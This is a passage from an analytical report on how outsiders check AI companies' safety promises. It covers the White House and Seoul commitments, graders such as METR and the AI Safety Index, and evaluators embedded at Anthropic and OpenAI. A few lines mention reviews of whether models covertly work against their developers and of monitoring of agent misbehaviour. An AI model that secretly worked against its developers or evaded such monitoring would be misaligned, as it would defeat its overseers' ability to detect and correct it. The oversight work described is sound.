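The reviewers' low ratings also did not separate companies that failed to act from companies that failed to report. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings came from reports that companies never filed, and the rest came from reports that skipped a commitment. However, the accord included a promise of transparency to the public, so not reporting broke part of it. The reviewers also used a "not applicable" rating, for instance when a commitment on content policies made no sense for the chip designer Arm.

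Both studies relied entirely on evidence that the companies supplied. The Brennan Center obtained information that companies had never put on their websites, but its approach favored those that wrote the fullest answers. Wang and colleagues treated all 16 companies alike, but could credit only what the companies chose to publish. The Brennan Center recommended that signers of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors.

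### When the law requires publication

A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign that a requirement was not carried out when the law requires disclosure, as it did for the US government's own use of AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether federal agencies had carried out two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The Stanford researchers went through the three texts line by line and listed every action that an official "shall" take, such as publishing a plan. They arrived at 45 requirements and searched for public evidence of each in October and November 2022.

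The researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the commitments as implemented. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Nearly half of the agencies examined had published no inventory of their uses of AI, even when the researchers could find such uses.

Lawrence and colleagues could not see actions that agencies had kept private, so 40% may understate how much agencies did. This objection is much weaker than it was for the AI companies, because an agency that was required to publish an inventory and kept it private had not complied, while a company might have kept its promise about its weights without saying so publicly. The researchers also had direct evidence that some agencies with no inventory were using AI, so those agencies did have something to list.

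They blamed a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They recommended more resources and senior officials who would treat the duties as more than a formality. They also wanted future mandates to specify which agencies must comply, what counts as AI and how to interpret an agency's failure to respond. The last of these would make scores much less uncertain, because if every agency must either file an inventory or declare that it has nothing to report, an empty entry can only mean that the agency has not complied.

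The government seems to have responded. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, said President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set out tasks, responsible officials and deadlines much more clearly. After 90 days the White House reported 29 completed actions. The institute checked the 21 requirements due by then and could verify that 11 were fully implemented and eight were in progress.

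Agencies also became better at filing their plans. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, only 12% of the agencies covered had published the plan required by the 2019 order, whereas 86% filed a compliance plan or a written statement about their use of AI under a 2024 memo. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 86% covers only major departments and large independent agencies, which have more staff for such work. A filed plan also does not show that an agency is using AI more carefully. The study probably contributed to the improvement, since the new order fixed several faults it had identified, but Biden's White House also gave AI a higher priority.

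### The commitments after 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, but nobody undid the commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from the companies. FedScoop reported that between the 2024 election and Trump's return to office, only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they were sticking to the commitments. Amazon wrote to the Brennan Center on 28 January 2025 that it was still investing in AI safety "in line with those commitments". The Biden administration had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but that promise ended when it left office.

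Some companies continued to report on their own compliance. Wang and colleagues praised a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and matches them to its actions, though Anthropic chooses what to include. They disputed other companies' accounts. For example, Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

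The companies had said their commitments would last until there was new regulation, but the Trump administration has tried to limit state rules on AI. TechTarget's *How CIOs are responding to AI oversight uncertainty* describes a December 2025 executive order as an attempt to replace a patchwork of state rules with a more unified national approach. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that a June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

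That framework overlaps with the 2023 promise to share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the point for that promise, by agreeing to let a government institute test their models. More companies might now qualify, but a scorer working from public evidence would struggle to confirm it. By early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

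## Trackers and grades for the Seoul AI safety commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The earlier White House commitments set no deadline, and most of them did not require a company to publish anything. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists signers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

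A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on the severe risks it tests its most capable AI models for and what it will do if they reach set levels of danger. The signers promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. A threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. They promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to follow their frameworks and report publicly on how they were carrying them out.

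The commitments name no one to check whether companies keep them and set no penalty for breaking them. Companies may also change their approaches as the science develops, if they publish the changes and their reasons.

An outsider can ask whether a company has published a safety framework, whether the framework is good, and whether the company follows it. Four groups have done most of this checking. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published ones. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates the frameworks on risk management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' overall safety work.

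| Scorer | Is there a framework? | Is it good? | Is it followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Yes | Yes, judged against the Seoul promise | Only where there is public evidence |
| METR | Yes | Records which elements are present, not how strong they are | No |
| SaferAI | Covers published frameworks | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | Partly, from companies' own accounts and news reports |

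### Who published a framework

On 19 February 2025, just after the Paris summit, the Midas Project announced that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. A company fails this test by missing a single component, so Meta, which had published a framework, is in the same group as Mistral, which had not.

METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025 and the same number that December. Ten came from the original 16 signers and two from companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers with no framework (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) and treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases. By this count, 60% of the 20 signers had published a framework, the most basic part of the promise.

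The figure is lower if the framework must also contain what the company promised. METR checked each framework for nine elements. All 12 described some form of accountability and measures against the misuse of released models. But only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Six frameworks gave both sets of halting conditions: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Since the Seoul promise covered both development and deployment, a scorer could reasonably say that only six of the 20 signers, or 30%, had published what they promised.

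Even that may be generous, because an element counts as present however weak its wording is.

### What makes a framework good

SaferAI looks at how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The most useful part of its approach is checking for "if-then" pairs, in which a measurable sign of danger triggers a specific safeguard. Without such pairs, a company can find that a model is dangerous and only then decide what, if anything, to do about it.

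Google DeepMind's framework pairs each of its critical capability levels with a recommended level of protection against theft, on a scale developed by the think tank RAND. It recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research and a little more than level 2 for one that could help with cyberattacks. However, it describes the capability levels in words instead of test scores. xAI set numerical thresholds for some risks but did not link them to particular safeguards. Which framework a scorer preferred would depend on whether they placed more value on numerical thresholds or on safeguards tied to each threshold.

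*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. That is triple the median, which must be about 18%. The typical company can't easily argue that these practices are impractical, because its peers already use them. The remaining 46 points are for practices that no company had fully adopted.

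The same study found that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept vague commitments. If a company doesn't define what test result counts as crossing a threshold, nobody outside the company can show that it crossed one and carried on.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. The other 13 signers, including Amazon and Microsoft, get no grade.

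The institute used 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). For safety frameworks, it used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence. It collected documents, test results and news reports until 3 June 2026, and emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

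Seven reviewers then graded the companies from this evidence. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. On the written grading scale, a safety framework deserved an A if it was comprehensive, with clear thresholds and strong accountability, and a C if it outlined risks and safeguards but lacked clear thresholds or detail on governance. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It published some of the reviewers' comments but kept their individual grades confidential.

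| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR, December 2025) | Frameworks grade (index, 2026) | Overall grade and score (index, 2026) | Previous overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | B- | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | 9 | C- | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signer | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
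| xAI | 6 | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | Not a signer | F | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) | Not graded |

An A is worth 4.0 points, a C+ 2.3 and an F zero. The overall letters appear to be rounded down, which would explain why OpenAI's 2.28, 0.02 short of a C+, became a C. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI has a C+ for the same score. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six domains, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step would have kept it at C+. OpenAI's apparent fall since the previous edition is therefore weak evidence that its safety work got worse.

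### Why the scorers disagree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta tie in METR's comparison because each framework contains all nine elements. The index rates them differently because its reviewers judged the substance of those elements. They found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and criticised Meta for not disclosing some thresholds and for giving its board no stated power over releases.

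xAI and Z.ai change places depending on the question. xAI published a framework and Z.ai did not, so on the central Seoul promise xAI did better. The index nevertheless places Z.ai above xAI overall. Frameworks make up only one-sixth of the overall score, and xAI received an F for current harms, partly over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Someone who wanted to know whether companies had kept the Seoul commitments could easily be misled by the overall grade.

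The reviewers also departed from their own scale. It reserves an F for companies with "no credible framework", which describes Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. But Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams. xAI, which had published a framework, was graded only one step higher, so the grades offer companies little reward for publishing one.

Yes-or-no comparisons can also produce disagreement. METR credited version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The Future of Life Institute found that the same version contains no commitment to pause. METR may have counted Google's rule that a governance body must accept the remaining risk before a model is released, which would explain the credit for deployment but not for development.

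None of the scorers has good evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The index lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" theirs, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status came from its own survey answer, and Meta's entry uses the same wording. On that measure Meta is ahead of OpenAI, although the reviewers thought Meta's framework was worse. The institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume official reports were truthful.

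Relying on companies' own accounts can also penalise honesty. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when external testing took place relative to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The index criticised OpenAI for the late testing and recommended testing before broad internal use. Companies that disclosed nothing about the timing may have done the same or worse.

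### The graders' own positions

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. These views affect what the index measures. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but no leader of the other eight companies did. A company could follow its safety framework perfectly and still disagree with that statement.

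The existential safety domain has a larger effect. It covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, which the institute acknowledges leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Six of the nine companies received an F, and the highest grade was a D+. If the domain grades round down as the overall ones do, leaving this domain out would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's to about 2.4, a C+. The top four would stay in the same order. The institute's concerns therefore lower the industry's grades, but they don't explain why Anthropic leads and Meta trails.

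Some of the panel's claims go further than the evidence. In a comment published with the index, Russell said that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI, one of the companies that loosened its promises, may relax its requirements only if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards and the overall risk of severe harm does not rise. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This is not a plan to release unsafe models, though OpenAI might not apply the conditions strictly.

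A more practical problem is that the individual grades are secret. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score on the White House commitments, so readers could spot inconsistent decisions. Readers of the index can't tell whether the seven reviewers agreed about a company or whether one harsh grade pulled down the average. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers.

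The frameworks also favour a particular way of regulating. Publishing a voluntary policy is common in the United States, while Chinese companies answer mainly to binding rules and government standards, so the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so their low framework grades do not mean they broke a promise.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

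In most of the earlier cases, the recipient of a recommendation could ignore it but not edit it. A company, however, can change its own safety framework at any time. The Future of Life Institute traced how four companies changed their wording on pausing.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
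| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or below after safeguards | May adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold" deployment or development, then "may" do so | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | Stop development at the highest danger level | Develop with safeguards |

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the longest history. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. The first, from September 2023, defined a series of AI safety levels, each with its own safety procedures. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the procedures for the next level, regardless of what competitors did.

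Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that taking strong measures regardless of what competitors did could be counterproductive. This argument has some merit. If a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones may end up with the most advanced models, and the careful company loses its influence over the industry. One of the index's reviewers replied that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", since every developer can point to a competitor that is doing less. The reviewer's objection is stronger when the framework is judged as a commitment, because a promise that lapses when competition gets tough gives outsiders little protection when they would most need it.

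The 2026 versions also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must now both approve a decision to go ahead if comparisons with competitors played a major role in it. The newer policy therefore gives outsiders more information and Anthropic more freedom to continue.

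Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model needs safeguards it has not finished building, while a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic would have to wait. Under the 2026 version, it could decide that it no longer had a significant lead, get the required approvals and proceed. Its score would therefore depend on which version it was graded against.

| Yardstick | Result if Anthropic proceeds |
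|---|---|
| Its 2023 policy | Broken promise |
| Its 2026 policy | Compliant, if it got the approvals and published its reasoning |
| The Seoul commitments | Disputed |
| Competitors' practice | Possibly still the best in the industry |

The Seoul result is disputed because one clause lets approaches evolve. The clause refers to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. Under a literal reading, a signer can change even that promise if it publishes its reasons, which Anthropic did. But the clause begins by citing the evolving state of the science, and Anthropic's main reason was its competitors' behaviour. The governments that announced the commitments could clarify which reading they intended.

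Weakening a promise is also different from breaking it. A company breaks a promise to pause only if a model reaches the danger level and the company carries on regardless. The index shows that four companies made their promises easier to keep. That is a serious finding, but showing a breach would require evidence about particular models.

The overall grades barely reflect the change. Anthropic got a C+ in the editions before and after version 3.0. OpenAI's grade fell, although OpenAI had not revised its framework since April 2025, before either edition. Reviewers may have weighed Anthropic's new reporting duties against the lost promise to pause, but readers can't check because the institute doesn't publish the weights. The reviewers also assessed an outdated version of Anthropic's framework, version 3.2 from April 2026. METR lists a version 3.3 from May, before the institute stopped collecting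 evidence.

Because companies can rewrite their policies, a scorer can grade them twice each time, once against the policy in force and once against a fixed earlier version. The Solarium reviewers could see backsliding in 2025 because they had scored the same 82 recommendations every year. The choice of fixed version matters because Google DeepMind's first version, which used "would", was in force when Google signed in Seoul, but the second, which used "may", was in place by the Paris deadline. The version in force at signing is the better yardstick, because a company that knows the deadline in advance could soften its wording just before it.

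### Did companies respond to their grades?

Public criticism does not seem to have persuaded many companies to publish a framework for the first time. METR's count of companies with published frameworks stayed at 12 between March and December 2025, after the Midas Project had named companies that fell short. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

Companies that already had a document have made more changes, but the graders' influence is hard to separate from other causes. xAI finalized its February 2025 draft that August, a month after the institute published an earlier edition of the index. xAI had probably always planned to finish it, since it called the first version a draft. Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026, adding the risk that people lose control of an AI system and promising a report with each major release. Its overall grade rose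 from D to D+, even though the rewrite also removed one of its most important promises, to stop development at the highest danger level. The institute itself links the recent revisions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

The survey is better evidence that companies react to the index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies at first showed little or no interest in taking part, but that more than half answered in 2026. He also said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and Axios reported no example of a decision that had changed. Answering the survey is also one of the index's indicators, so companies may take part simply to improve their grade. The answers did give outsiders useful information, though. Google DeepMind shared details of its internal whistleblowing policy,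 and OpenAI confirmed that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body of serious incidents.

Companies can also stop answering. xAI did not respond in 2026, for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F, with no further penalty. The British government, which had helped to announce the commitments, last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, to add new signers. That was days before the deadline, so the update could not record who had met it.

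Mistral, which came last, responded to its grade by telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because the businesses that use those models build in their own safety controls. It added that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to some of the index's indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Meta's framework covers models with openly released weights, and the Seoul commitments that Mistral signed contain no exemption for them.

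## Independent reviewers inside AI companies

None of the groups grading the Seoul commitments could check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. Amodei cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

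*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Both companies also made a looser promise, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### The terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to six people from METR, the non-profit that also compares companies' published frameworks. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

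OpenAI signed up four groups a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, allows the groups to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Reviewer and company | What it examines | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, for six people | Narrow redactions |
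| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI chose the run |
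| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's, using Goodfire's tools | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

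OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR project, on its systems for monitoring AI agents.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, gives the most detailed public terms for placing reviewers inside an AI company. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The committee could question OpenAI's managers about findings that the public never sees. That is closer to accountability than publication alone, though the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

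Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has similar protection. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly essential to the deal.

Most of the reviewers are not on the companies' payrolls. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mainly to analyse data. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing, equipment and a workspace. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a more commercial relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered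 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

These arrangements have a narrower purpose than the one Amodei described. The four OpenAI projects test particular claims about models and monitoring, such as Apollo's first claim, that training did not reward subversion. This work is useful, and a false claim of that kind might matter more than a missed procedure. But none of the projects checks whether the company has followed its safety framework, so a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI kept its promises would have to infer it from findings on other questions.

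A company can also exclude the hardest recommendations when it sets a review's scope. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open model in 2025, OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days (METR 2025). That limit made follow-up easier but excluded slower changes.

### One check, from August to November

METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest example so far of a reviewer working inside a company to test its claims about itself. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that help build better models could advance faster than people can check them.

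Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets it when both of these are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
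2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR's reviewers read a longer, private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the company's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

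The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR needed the private version to know that Anthropic's public statement was more confident than its internal one.

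METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR studied benchmark scores, computing use, headcount and the use of AI inside the company, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. It did not ask to use Anthropic's unreleased models.

| Measure | How fast Anthropic was improving, compared with its earlier pace |
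|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times |
| Figures that would not have surprised the team | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The table's earlier pace is Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained period for comparison. If a hypothetical company's models gained 10 points a year on average, 12 a year during their best stretch, and 19 a year now, they would be improving 1.9 times as fast as the average but only about 1.6 times as fast as the best stretch. Brinsa notes that a slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks,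 while the threshold concerns capabilities overall.

The second part of the threshold depends on why progress sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff also estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, the company's models could have improved only twice as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and many ideas fail.

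Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's ranges are wide, so this conclusion is reasonable but not proven.

### Did METR change Anthropic's mind?

Anthropic had begun to change its public position before METR published its estimate. Earlier that week, in a filing for its sale of shares, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's estimate, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

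Anthropic changed its position on the threshold from "not yet" to "met" in about three months. METR, an outside body with inside access, had publicly disputed the first position before the company adopted the second, but this does not show that METR caused the change. The first filing suggests that Anthropic was already close to declaring the threshold met. METR could have influenced that filing too, since its staff had been asking questions inside the company since August. Anthropic also had the right to redact the estimate, so it must have seen a version before publication.

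The share sale is another possible cause. Investors can sue over misleading statements in the sale's filings, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to prefer early disclosure whatever METR found. New internal results could also have changed the company's expectations. Anthropic's internal records of when and why it made the decision would be the best evidence.

Relying on expected progress also allowed Anthropic to treat the threshold as met without accepting METR's view of its current models, since the policy says "observe or expect". But this left unresolved the dispute over the August report, about whether Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. A score based only on the final status would show that the company had applied its policy, but not whether it had done so late.

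An earlier review is better evidence of influence, at least over wording. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the same section of Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". It published one review of the text it had received and another that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Readers can use the two reviews to match each objection to a change in the report, which they cannot do for the November announcement.

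### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

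Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and if fast progress is the danger, publishing the method could make it worse. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions also prevent outsiders from testing whether commercial interests influenced what the company withheld. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

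The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much readers will learn from it. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto METR's review of another section of the August report outright. Yet Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on the company's internal risk report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal. In the acceleration study, METR had stronger rights and saw far more, but readers saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on its earlier pilot with four companies, had few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

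A simple count of redactions would therefore penalise the companies that show reviewers the most. A more useful measure would be whether someone other than the reviewer can see the unredacted evidence. Transluce's full report will go to a board committee. A regulator bound to secrecy could play the same role and would be more independent of the company.

Reviewers also lack agreed tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or reject. The acceleration threshold was unusually precise, with a number and a stated cause, yet METR and Anthropic could still disagree about whether the company had reached it. A promise to have "appropriate safeguards" would leave far more room for disagreement.

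### How independent are the reviewers?

Gyges argued in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that accounting rules would probably require METR to withdraw from such an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

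The last point is the strongest. A bank cannot remove its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and it could decline individual requests during the acceleration study. A reviewer who expects to need access again has a reason to soften their criticism. Personal ties might also lead reviewers to do this unintentionally.

METR's record since then counts against the claim that it is captured. It criticised the evidence in one Anthropic report and the presentation of another, and it published a finding that could have embarrassed the company just before a share sale. METR's *Updates* also records about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, which makes METR less dependent on any one company's goodwill. But readers can't tell from published criticism what a reviewer chose not to investigate, or what the reviewer softened in conversation before publication. The clearest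 sign of pressure would be a company ending a reviewer's access after a harsh report, and the reviewer's right to disclose that would matter more than most of the other terms.

Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on how much access reviewers have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

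The rule on employees is the most worrying limit on checking a company's commitments, because staff who know that a written procedure isn't followed are unlikely to say so through their employer. Redactions are less worrying because they only affect what the reviewer can publish.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute had already arisen over who may talk to reviewers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in its October article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

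OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

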